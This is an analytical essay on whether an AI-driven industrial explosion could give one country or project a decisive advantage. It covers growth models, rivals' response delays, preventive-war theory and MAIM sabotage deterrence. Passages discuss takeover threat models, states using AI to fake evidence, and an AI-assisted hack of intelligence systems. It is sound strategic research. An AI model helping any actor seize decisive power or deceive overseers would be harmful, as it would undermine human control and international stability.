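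Improvements must be in use before they can help produce further improvements. Ord calls the time for one round of this feedback loop the generation time. If every round takes at least a fixed minimum time, only a limited number of rounds fit before any given date, so output stays finite however much each round adds. Output could become infinite by a given date only if the length of the rounds shrank towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

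Growth can still be extremely fast under such a limit. Li and colleagues model a case where each improvement takes three months to deploy, and find that the logarithm of capability, and so the number of doublings so far, eventually doubles about every six months.

For an industrial explosion, the obvious minimum is construction time. The construction equation from earlier, g = r·e^(−g·d), shows its effect. Suppose output starts with a one-year doubling time, capital productivity r doubles every three doublings of output, and new capital always takes three months to start producing. The table applies the equation to each doubling and compares the result with the same acceleration without the delay.

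| | No construction delay | 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the first 3 doublings | 29 months | 30 months |
| Time for the first 10 doublings | 52 months | 61 months |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.5 months | 2.7 months |
| Output after 58 months | No limit | About 500 times the starting level |

The delay keeps growth from becoming infinite, but it hardly changes the first three doublings, when a rival would have to respond. Physical limits would therefore come too late to help a rival much if its threshold were only a few doublings away. A longer construction time or a shortage of an essential material could slow growth sooner.

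### Months ahead and times larger

If two countries follow the same accelerating path, the follower reaches each level of output a fixed number of months after the leader, but the ratio between their outputs grows. The table assumes that the growth rate doubles every three times output doubles.

| Leader's next doubling takes | Output ratio with a 6-month lead | Output ratio with a 12-month lead |
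|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 months | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| 1.5 months | 6.1 | 18.6 |

The leader moves from the top row to the bottom one in a little over four years. Over that time, a rival that stays six months behind would see a constant gap if it counted only the months, but its output would fall from about three-quarters of the leader's to a sixth.

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) derives a similar result for a poor country that adopts AI D years later than it could have. The income it loses depends on the extra growth it would already have had without the delay. The gap between its income with and without the delay widens while growth accelerates and for D years afterwards, then stays at a factor of e^(B·D), where B is the total rise in the annual growth rate. A rise of 16 percentage points and a delay of ten years give a factor of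 about five. The accompanying post, *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*, compares this to cyclists reaching a downhill stretch of the Tour de France. Each rider speeds up on reaching the slope, so a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its retraction

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) estimates that a state would need a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years to decide a contest with other states. It starts from Paul Christiano's prediction that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Dividing the 30-year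 lead by Christiano's factor of 10 to 100 gives the estimate.

The historical claim is only a judgment about how hypothetical wars would have gone. A fleet that could sink every older ship might still not have been able to occupy every country. No country got 30 years ahead of all the others during the Industrial Revolution, so Kokotajlo also had to explain how an AI project could keep a comparable lead.

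Kokotajlo concluded that there was at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world, even if AI developed gradually, because it could keep discoveries secret. In his model, every project can use all published discoveries plus the ones it has kept to itself, so the project with the most secrets makes the fastest progress, even if the rest of the world together discovers more. Leaks and spying would not speed up along with research, because people and their institutions would work much as they do now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Investors or governments could support a project for years, so it would not have to reveal its discoveries by selling products.

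Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but entrepreneurs and spies smuggled it out. Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project. That reply defends the argument about projects but weakens it for a country with surging growth, which would have to keep secrets across thousands of factories.

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake in his argument that a project could easily keep its lead, and withdrew it. He had confused a lead in secret discoveries with a lead in time. If everyone makes discoveries ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secrets to stay the same number of years ahead.

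Kokotajlo explained the mistake with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. The cars represent projects that rely entirely on their own discoveries. If 90% of the leading car's acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, representing published discoveries, the distance grows only slightly, and at the higher speed the second car covers it in much less than three seconds. If most progress is shared, keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years was in the twentieth century.

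Kokotajlo still held that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive and that leads of this size are fairly common. A single company that did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably also have a decisive advantage. But Kokotajlo no longer expected that a time lead would normally last.

If shared progress speeds up growth equally for the leader and its rival, the leader's time lead shrinks, but the ratio of their outputs neither grows nor shrinks. Suppose output doubles every ten years and the leader is three years ahead, so it produces 23% more than its rival. If both then grow ten times faster, the lead shrinks to 3.6 months and the doubling time to one year, so the leader still produces 23% more.

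### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers a similar question in terms of economic size. If a country's growth rate rises with its output, the larger of two countries grows faster. In the simplest version, where the growth rate is proportional to output, a country that starts with an output of 150 reaches 600 by the time one that starts at 100 reaches 200. The smaller country follows the same path, a fixed time behind. Davidson calculates that a country 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth. If it kept that 14-year lead until output doubled every two years, it would be 128 times larger.

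Trade weakens this argument because countries that trade grow as one large economy. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the other three-quarters if they traded among themselves and had the same technology. Davidson replies that a leader in AI might first rise above half of world output. Britain's share grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce more than 70% of the total. But Britain started from a tiny base and took four centuries, so it is a weak guide to what a country could do in a few years from a quarter of world output. An alliance is a more convincing candidate, since the United States and its main allies already produce slightly more than half.

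No country is self-sufficient either. Davidson imagines that a break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third, partly because nobody could quickly replace specialised suppliers such as ASML. The reply is that fast growth would soon make up the loss. Recovery takes 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year but less than five months if it doubles every three months. At the slower rate, the recovery alone would give a rival time for several of the responses in the previous section. Davidson thinks a leader would more likely reduce trade gradually, or threaten a break to negotiate better terms.

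Davidson also considers whether an alliance would fear setting a precedent. If 51 members of a group of 100 could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the other 25. A shared ideology might hold an alliance together, and within a single country the government could stop one region from breaking away.

Davidson considers copying the strongest objection to the idea that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world. Countries behind the frontier can grow quickly by adopting technology that others have developed, as Japan and China did. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computing, made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign buyers can take robots and chips apart to copy them. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader could probably still outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated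 effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that seized power or an alliance of democracies that extended today's export controls might make that effort.

Some economic models predict no such divergence. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) projects that the United States will produce 25.3% of world output in 2100 and China 16.9%, even in its scenario of transformative AI, where capital's share grows ten times faster than it has recently. That scenario is still far from an economy in which machines build more machines without workers, so the projection mainly shows that a large role for AI is not enough for one country to outgrow the rest.

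### Copying has to be faster than doubling

A rival that takes c months to copy and fully use each of the leader's new technologies is as far behind as one that started c months late. At a steady doubling time of T months, the leader's output is 2^(c/T) times the rival's. To keep that ratio below R, the rival must copy in less than T·log₂(R) months, which is one doubling time for a ratio of two and two doubling times for a ratio of four. If copying took six months, the leader's output would be 1.4 times the rival's if output doubled every year, 4 times if it doubled every three months, and 64 times if it doubled every month.

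Copying times vary widely. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI announced o1. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI* cites research finding that poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and that smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. A rival great power would copy faster than a poor country, but it would still take longer to copy new factories than new software. If the copying time stays fixed while growth accelerates, the doubling time eventually becomes shorter than the copying time, and copying no longer keeps the rival close.

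In the comments on Forethought's essay, Davidson argued that copying would speed up too. If the economy grew 100 times faster, goods would travel and spread faster, and an AI that could invent a machine quickly could copy a finished one even faster. Kokotajlo replied that this works only if the copier has an equally good AI. German engineers without such an AI would still need months or years to understand a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. A rival whose AI was six months behind would copy faster than people could, but much more slowly than the leader invented.

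Davidson accepted that such a rival might be too slow while AI software was improving explosively, but argued that software progress would eventually slow and other countries would then get AI about as good as the leader's. They could catch up if industrial growth still had many years to run. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so the leader would already have most of the world's useful machinery by the time its rivals had comparable AI.

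Binder's estimates favour Davidson here. Even in the fastest case, energy output takes more than two years to double after full automation, so a six-month lead in AI would end before the leader's economy had doubled. Davidson calculates that a company starting with $1 trillion of physical capital would need nearly nine doublings to overtake the $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world. If its lead in AI lasted nine months, it would have to double its capital about once a month. At Binder's central doubling time of four to eight months, it would end the nine months with between $2 trillion and $5 trillion.

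## Whether delays would shrink as growth speeds up

Davidson expects AI to speed up copying, and it could also speed up a rival's response. AI could read satellite images, trade records and intercepted messages continuously and draft an assessment within hours. Automated factories could then build what the government ordered. That would undermine the premise that delays stay fixed as growth speeds up. But ministers, courts and allied governments would still need time to read, argue and agree.

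### A limit on how far the delay can fall

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The rest takes as long as before and soon accounts for most of the running time. The same reasoning applies to a government. If AI speeds up M months of its delay by a factor k and cannot speed up the other H months, the total delay is

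L = H + M/k

Suppose AI could speed up 12 months of an 18-month delay tenfold but could not shorten the other six. The delay would fall to 6 + 1.2 = 7.2 months. Making the AI ten times faster again would save only about one more month, and even infinitely fast AI would leave a delay of six months. With two doublings between the first sign and the decisive threshold, the delay would leave no time before the threshold once the doubling time fell to 9 months without AI, 3.6 months with the tenfold speed-up, or 3 months with infinitely fast AI.

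The table divides the 18 months among the stages of a response. The division is a guess, meant only to show how the balance changes.

| Stage | Months today | AI can speed up | AI cannot speed up | Months after a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| Decision | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Implementation | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 6 | 7.2 |

Deciding takes up a sixth of the delay today but more than a third after the speed-up. At that point, deciding one month sooner would shorten the delay almost as much as making the AI infinitely fast.

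A tenfold speed-up is probably too optimistic for construction. Binder's robot crews would build a factory only about four times as fast as today's builders. If the seven months of implementation shrank fourfold, the total delay would be about 8.3 months and the window would close at a doubling time of 4.1 months.

Running stages in parallel, as Operation Warp Speed did, saves a rival less time once it has AI. Overlapping the human and machine steps completely would cut the delay from 18 months to 12 for a rival without AI, but only from 7.2 months to 6 for a rival with it.

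### Time savings so far

Agencies have reported very large time savings on single tasks. Frank Whitworth, head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, says the agency made 7,500 maps in 7.5 weeks, a job that would once have taken 7.5 years (Defense One, *Fight AI-powered cyber attacks with AI tools, intelligence leaders say*, 2025). He credited this 52-fold speedup to "good old-fashioned automation", not AI. Map-making is also a routine task with a known result, unlike working out what a secret factory produces.

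In the UK, an AI tool called Consult took two hours to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes, and experts then spent 22 hours checking its work, according to PublicTechnology. An instant tool would therefore have cut the 24 hours by only a twelfth. The steps around the analysis took far longer. The review accepted evidence for eight weeks, and its recommendations would then shape new laws, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament.

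Intelligence analysis seems to follow the same pattern. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says that an analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days while agencies coordinate, check sources and approve the product. It warns that faster collection can overwhelm the people who coordinate. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the CIA has used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and plans to give analysts AI assistants that help draft key judgments. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster" with AI. But the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said a person would always have to "double-, triple-check" that the output complied with the law,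 according to Executive Gov.

War has produced the fastest results. The Cipher Brief describes a 38-day American air campaign against Iran in which AI combined targeting data in real time to support strikes on roughly 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. GovCIO quotes a speaker who doubted that manual methods could keep 1,000 targets a day up to date. The campaign is good evidence that AI can speed up analysis and planning once leaders have decided to fight, but the 38 days do not include the time they took to decide.

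### What stays at human speed

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this imbalance with a thought experiment in which technology advances at its normal pace, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of normal waking time. People would have less time to understand each development and would feel more pressure to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but warn that treaties and new institutions might not become much quicker to negotiate.

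They also point out that governments may be slow to adopt available AI. Purchasing and data privacy rules can prevent its use, and officials may not trust it. At the CIA, buying technology used to take up to 24 months, followed by a nine-month security review, the Chinese financial site 中财网 reported in *AI成“数字核武器” CIA半年签400技术合同* (2026). An analyst could therefore receive a model nearly three years after the agency chose it. The CIA now wants to complete most purchases within six months. Its director, John Ratcliffe, says it cannot wait for "a risk-free approach", according to *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

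However, human steps vary in length. Kennedy decided on a quarantine in six days, while the American government took up to 19 months to act on advice about chip-making equipment. A government that was frightened enough could move much faster than average. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine AI delegates that could share their governments' secrets with each other, reveal only the final agreement and forget everything else. Such delegates might shorten negotiations, and better monitoring might make agreements easier to verify, but governments could not rely on either today.

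Suppose a surging economy's doubling time fell from 12 months to three. A rival government would have to cut its delay from 18 months to 4.5 to keep it at 1.5 doublings. If AI had already reduced the machine part to 1.2 months, the human part would have to fall from six months to 3.3. That seems possible for a blockade or an emergency purchase, but much harder for a treaty or a law that needs the consent of several parliaments. Delays would therefore probably shrink proportionally less than doubling times, though the premise that they stay fixed is too strong.

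### Measuring the economy sooner

AI could also shorten the publication delay by estimating official figures before they come out, which economists call nowcasting. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four AI models from 2025 search the web and estimate 16 American indicators every hour until their release. They scored the estimates by how well these explained the stock market's reaction to each release, on a scale where Bloomberg's survey of professional economists scores zero. The best model, GPT-5, scored 0.004, effectively tying with the economists. The models did better than the economists on production and housing but worse on consumer demand and inflation.

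The GDP nowcasts began at about the end of the quarter, a month before the official figure normally appears. An economy that doubles every three months grows by 26% in a month, so having an estimate a month earlier would be useful but not decisive. Nowcasts would help more when official data are delayed for longer, as in the 2025 shutdown.

Nowcasts may not work as well in a surge. In a later test, a team of AI agents that checked one another's work scored 0.020, while a single agent using the same model scored −0.080. The team did better partly because it stayed closer to the economists' consensus. Its predicted surprises averaged 0.26 on a standard scale, compared with 0.97 for the single agent's and 0.62 for actual surprises. Staying close to the consensus helps in normal times, but a surge would be a huge surprise, and a system that stays close to the consensus could underestimate it.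 The test also covered few releases and only the United States.

Payroll records are another fast source. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses monthly data from ADP, a company that handles pay for one in six American workers. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment has grown even in the most exposed occupations. The sample includes only firms with continuous records over five years, so it would miss a newly founded automated manufacturer, and such a firm would have few employees to record. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) suggests comparing spending on human payroll with spending on AI, which would suit such firms better.

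The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's list of takeoff signs includes a measure even closer to an industrial explosion. It is the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to the owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make the product, and everything needed to make it, without human labour. The lab finds that this share is flat or slightly falling for electronics. It compares one-year averages, which would delay detection of a modest change but hardly hide an explosive one. If growth jumped from 2% to 100% for a single quarter, the one-year average would already be above 26%.

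Other proposals would improve the official statistics. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) recommends 11 changes in the United States, including questions about AI in the regular survey of hiring and layoffs, counts of new AI businesses, and agreements for AI companies to share usage data with statistical agencies. Two senators, one from each party, are also pressing for better data on AI and work, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

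These proposals would mainly help a country observe its own economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that many of the most informative signs of automated AI research, such as the number of experiments that AI agents run, are private to the leading companies. A foreign rival would benefit only if the surging country published the data or the rival stole it.

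### Rivals with and without advanced AI

How much a rival gains from AI depends on what kind of AI it has and whether it also has automated industry. The table divides the 18-month delay as before and again allows two doublings. It assumes that the leader's AI works ten times as fast as people and that this speed-up doubles every six months, so a rival six months behind gets a fivefold speed-up.

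| Rival's position | Total delay in months | Doubling time at which the window closes |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 18 | 9 months |
| AI for analysis and planning, ordinary industry | 13.5 | 6.8 months |
| AI and automated industry, six months behind | 8.4 | 4.2 months |
| AI and automated industry, level with the leader | 7.2 | 3.6 months |

Being six months behind in AI adds only 1.2 months to the delay, because steps done by people take up most of the remaining time. Having no advanced AI adds nearly 11 months. The rival with automated industry has a further advantage not shown in the table, because its own economy would also be growing quickly. But it would need to have automated factories before the surge became obvious, and a country without them would first have to go through Binder's slow start.

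A country can also buy AI for analysis from abroad, but the seller can withdraw it, as the American order against Fable 5 showed. Governments whose own companies lead in AI face less of this risk and may see new models early. A June 2026 executive order sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the US government models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before other trusted partners (Defense One, 2026). The early access is meant for testing, and a month's lead changes the delay very little, but officials would at least learn what the newest AI can do.

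### The cost of removing human checks

If human steps account for most of the remaining delay, a government may want to remove them, but some of those steps have prevented disasters. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had only minutes to judge the warning. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. An automatic system that relied on the satellites would have passed on the warning as genuine.

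During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly believed that war had begun, and Vasily Arkhipov, a fellow officer, persuaded him not to fire a nuclear torpedo. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if events had moved ten times faster, Arkhipov would have had less than an hour. They also quote Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations and wrote that if the government had had to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

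Checking for a surge more often also produces more false alarms. Suppose a system watches 1,000 economic series, and each check of a series has a one-in-a-million chance of raising a false alarm. On average, the system would raise one every 2.7 years if it checked daily, and one every six weeks if it checked hourly and the errors were independent. Stricter alarm thresholds would prevent most of these false alarms while delaying detection only slightly. They would not help against an error that affects many series at once, such as a faulty satellite or a corrupted database.

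Economic surges leave far more time for checking than missiles do. If output doubles every six months, the economy grows by less than 3% during a week of human review. It grows by 5.5% if the doubling time is three months, and by 17% if it is one month. A week's review before a blockade or a strike therefore allows little further growth unless the economy is growing extraordinarily fast. Governments would save more time by shortening the months of bargaining and hesitation, which they could partly do by preparing legal powers and agreements with allies beforehand.

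Faster work can also make analysis worse without causing any obvious mistake. Justin Edmondson, an analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital systems that reward speed and clear presentation make it harder for analysts to develop a deeper understanding or to hold back when they are unsure. This would be especially harmful in assessing an industrial explosion, because analysts would have no earlier case to compare it with.

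### AI used to confuse observers

The surging country could use AI to mislead its rivals, for instance with convincing fake company accounts, shipping records and internal messages. Faking a document takes much less work than checking one. Thousands of factories are harder to hide, so deception would mainly distort estimates of their output.

It could also attack the systems that analysts use. Hackers disrupted an unclassified system that CIA analysts and others use to examine public information, and are believed to have used an AI hacking tool called ARTEX, according to Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI*. Officials reportedly said that they had resolved the disruption and that it had not affected classified systems. The incident shows that the tools that speed up analysis are themselves targets, although it did not involve planting false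 evidence. Fortune (2024) earlier noted that adversaries could steal or poison the AI models that intelligence agencies use.

Even a modest loss of accuracy could cancel much of the time that AI saves. In the earlier example, analysts whose estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 had to wait for 1.17 doublings to confirm growth. If deception raised the possible error to a factor of two, they would have to wait for two full doublings, leaving a rival only 1.17 doublings to respond instead of two. With the AI-assisted delay of 7.2 months, the rival's window would then close at a doubling time of 6.2 months instead of 3.6, which cancels about half of the improvement over a rival without AI. If better sensors reduced the error factor to 1.2, the window would close at 2.7 months.

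Deception can also slow a response by making leaders doubt genuine evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people who know how well AI can argue for false claims may become harder to persuade of anything, and that leaders may struggle to choose between conflicting advice from different AI systems. A minister who received an alarming assessment within an hour might spend weeks deciding whether to believe it.

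## Acting before the evidence arrives

Every delay calculated so far starts with a detectable sign of growth. A rival that expected to run out of time could start earlier, by acting on a forecast or on the AI abilities that must exist before output can surge. It could also agree with the other country in advance on what neither may build. Starting early gains months, but the rival would be acting on weaker evidence, and some early actions are acts of war.

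### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides want, so both should prefer a bargain that reflects how a war would probably end. In an example from *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a country has an 80% chance of beating its neighbour. Both do better if they split whatever they are disputing roughly 80 to 20 without fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives essentially two reasons why states fight anyway. They hide their true strength and resolve, and they cannot commit to keeping a bargain.

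The inability to commit matters most when one country is growing much faster than another. The faster-growing country would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and its rival would like to accept. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know the promise would be worthless once the faster-growing country was dominant. The rival may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

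Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power has to be. Two countries divide a stake worth 1 in each period. The surging country would win a war with probability p now and p + Δ in the next period, and war destroys a share d of the stake. If the rival fights now, it can expect

(1 − p)·(1 − d)

If it waits, the surging country will accept no less than it could get by fighting later. The most the rival can then keep is

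1 − (p + Δ)·(1 − d)

For patient countries, which care much more about the long run than about the current period, fighting now is better when

Δ·(1 − d) > d

Suppose a country's chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' combined output. Starting from equal output, one doubling raises the surging country's chance from 50% to 67%, and two raise it to 80%. If war destroys 20% of the stake, the critical shift is 25 points, from 50% to 75%, which takes about 1.6 doublings. If war instead costs the two countries a fixed total of 20 points, whoever wins, the critical shift is 20 points, which takes about 1.2 doublings. With a six-month doubling time, the surging country would reach the critical shift in seven to ten months.

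The shift also has to be fast. A rival that can still fight in the next period loses only one period's shift by waiting, so it can keep putting off war if power shifts slowly. Powell leaves the length of a period open, but here it could be the time a rival needs to reassess and act. If that is 18 months, a country that starts with the same output as its rival meets the 25-point condition if its output doubles at least every 11 months or so. A country growing at China's present rate would gain less than two points on a stagnant rival over the same 18 months.

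If the two countries start with equal output, the surging country's chance of winning a war can rise by at most 50 percentage points. If war destroyed more than a third of the stake, even that shift would not justify the rival fighting now, which is one way to express nuclear deterrence. But this assumes that a later war would be as destructive as an early one. If war destroyed 20% of the stake now but only 5% after the surge, because machines did most of the fighting, a single doubling of the surging country's output would be enough to justify fighting now. The rival could expect 40% of the stake by fighting now but at most 37% by waiting.

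Powell describes two other routes to war that could apply to a surge. If attacking first gives either side a large enough advantage, no bargain is safe, because each side risks losing that advantage while it keeps talking. With 20% of the stake at risk, a first strike has to raise the attacker's chance of winning by 12.5 points and lower the victim's equally. Countries may also fight because permanent deterrence costs more than trying to remove the threat, which would soon be true for a rival that had to keep up with an arsenal doubling every six months.

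Better intelligence would not necessarily prevent war. In Powell's account, Britain made concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede, and it went to war.

### When the shift is uncertain

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investment, not from economic growth. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the investment, and peace prevails. If the rival cannot see it, a country may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence. The political scientist David Lake, writing on Duck of Minerva, points out that in their model an investment adds strength only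 after a lag, which gives the rival time to attack first. Construction time would create a similar lag in an industrial explosion.

This theory only partly fits an industrial explosion. Automation would be a choice, but a government would make that choice largely to get rich, and the threat of war is less likely to stop a country from doubling its income than from building a bomb.

Uncertainty also changes Powell's condition. If the shift happens with probability q, the rival expects a shift of q·Δ and does better by fighting now when q·Δ·(1 − d) > d. The table gives the lowest probability at which this holds for two countries with equal output.

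| Share of the stake that war destroys | Surge of 1 doubling | 2 doublings | 3 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 18% | 14% |
| 10% | 67% | 37% | 29% |
| 20% | Never | 83% | 64% |
| 30% | Never | Never | Never |

A rival that expected to lose little in a war might thus attack over a surge that it thought unlikely. This calculation assumes that the present is the last chance to attack. If the rival could wait for better evidence and still attack in time, the surge would have to be more likely to justify attacking now.

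The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a preventive war against weapons the invaders never found. Debs and Monteiro argue that their theory can explain the war without assuming that either government was irrational. Lake had argued that the war should push scholars to study how leaders misjudge. Iraq is a worrying precedent on either view, because even a rational government can go to war over a shift in power that isn't happening.

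It is also unclear whether fighting would solve the problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard theory never specifies how war removes the inability to commit. An attack that destroyed three-quarters of a surging economy's factories would set it back two doublings, which it could make up in a year if output doubled every six months. To prevent that recovery, the attacker would have to occupy the country, destroy something much harder to replace, or attack again.

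*Hedging for Better Bets* offers a less drastic option for a declining state that does not know whether a rising state's aims conflict with its own. The declining state can use limited containment, short of war, which makes faking cooperation less rewarding. If the rising state still cooperates, its cooperation is a more believable signal of its aims. In the paper's model, such signals can prevent war even when the power shift is large. But a surge in growth would leave few opportunities to send them. An economy that doubled every six months would grow sixteenfold in two years, and a containment policy reviewed once a year would get two reviews in that time.

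### Sabotage before the surge

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence that depends on AI abilities instead of economic output, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from trying. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, the sabotage would come before the other side had succeeded. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the likely means as cyberattacks on data centres and, at the extreme, strikes on computing and power infrastructure.

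The proposed trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. This could quickly lead to superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. For a rival worried about industry, this trigger comes early enough to be useful, because the first doubling in Binder's model is slow even after AI can do all work. But once capable AI was running thousands of factories, sabotaging a few data centres would achieve much less, so MAIM suits the period before an industrial explosion better than the explosion itself.

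The main objection is that rivals could not see the trigger in time. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that spies would watch chips, computing power and data centres, but the decisive advance might be a new algorithm, as DeepSeek's success suggested. The United States could mistake a Chinese stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence when China was only preparing a national cloud service. It could also miss a powerful new model design. Research spread over many laboratories would be harder to follow, and a fast breakthrough could be over before anyone recognised it.

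Arnold also worries that the target may treat monitoring as an attack, because an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it. And if each side thinks the other will strike as soon as it gets close, each has a reason to strike first. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence. *Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, adds that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage might not hold back progress for long.

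Hendrycks and Khoja, both of the Center for AI Safety, answer the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act. In their view, poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and rivals still seem unwilling to test the threshold.

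The reply about timing is weaker than it sounds, because a recursion lasting "months to years" could finish before a strike. With the 11-month delay estimated earlier, a strike would come soon enough for a two-year recursion but too late for a six-month one. Attackers could prepare a cyberattack in advance, but their government would still need to believe that the recursion had begun. The reply about visibility shows that MAIM need not make a race more dangerous, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work. Poor visibility harms deterrence that depends on seeing a trigger more than it harms a policy that doesn't.

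Another criticism, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is that a state has little incentive to halt its own AI project, because it would lose about as much as if rivals destroyed it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

### Limits agreed in advance

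An agreement on limits deals with the commitment problem more directly than a promise of good behaviour. The rival would not have to trust the surging country with a large advantage, because that country would agree not to acquire one. Monitoring would also be easier, because the rival would only need to find a violation, such as an undeclared data centre or more robots than a factory had declared, instead of measuring how fast an economy was growing.

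Finding a breach is more like confirming a single event than measuring a gradual rise. Governments could also decide on a response beforehand, and even prepare it. The table gives illustrative times in months. The last column assumes two doublings between the first sign and the decisive threshold.

| Approach | Assess | Decide | Carry out | Total delay | Doubling time at which the window closes |
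|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for evidence of growth | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Find a breach, response agreed | 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| Find a breach, response agreed and ready | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

Negotiators could lengthen the window further by setting the limit well below the decisive threshold. They could also set deadlines for finding a breach, like those the nuclear inspectors use.

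Inspections would also provide the transparency under which Debs and Monteiro expect peace. Hendrycks and Khoja favour both chips whose location inspectors can verify and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations, and expect the threat of sabotage to make states more willing to accept inspectors. The two approaches therefore overlap, but under an agreement both sides know what counts as a breach, and a country can prove its innocence by letting inspectors in.

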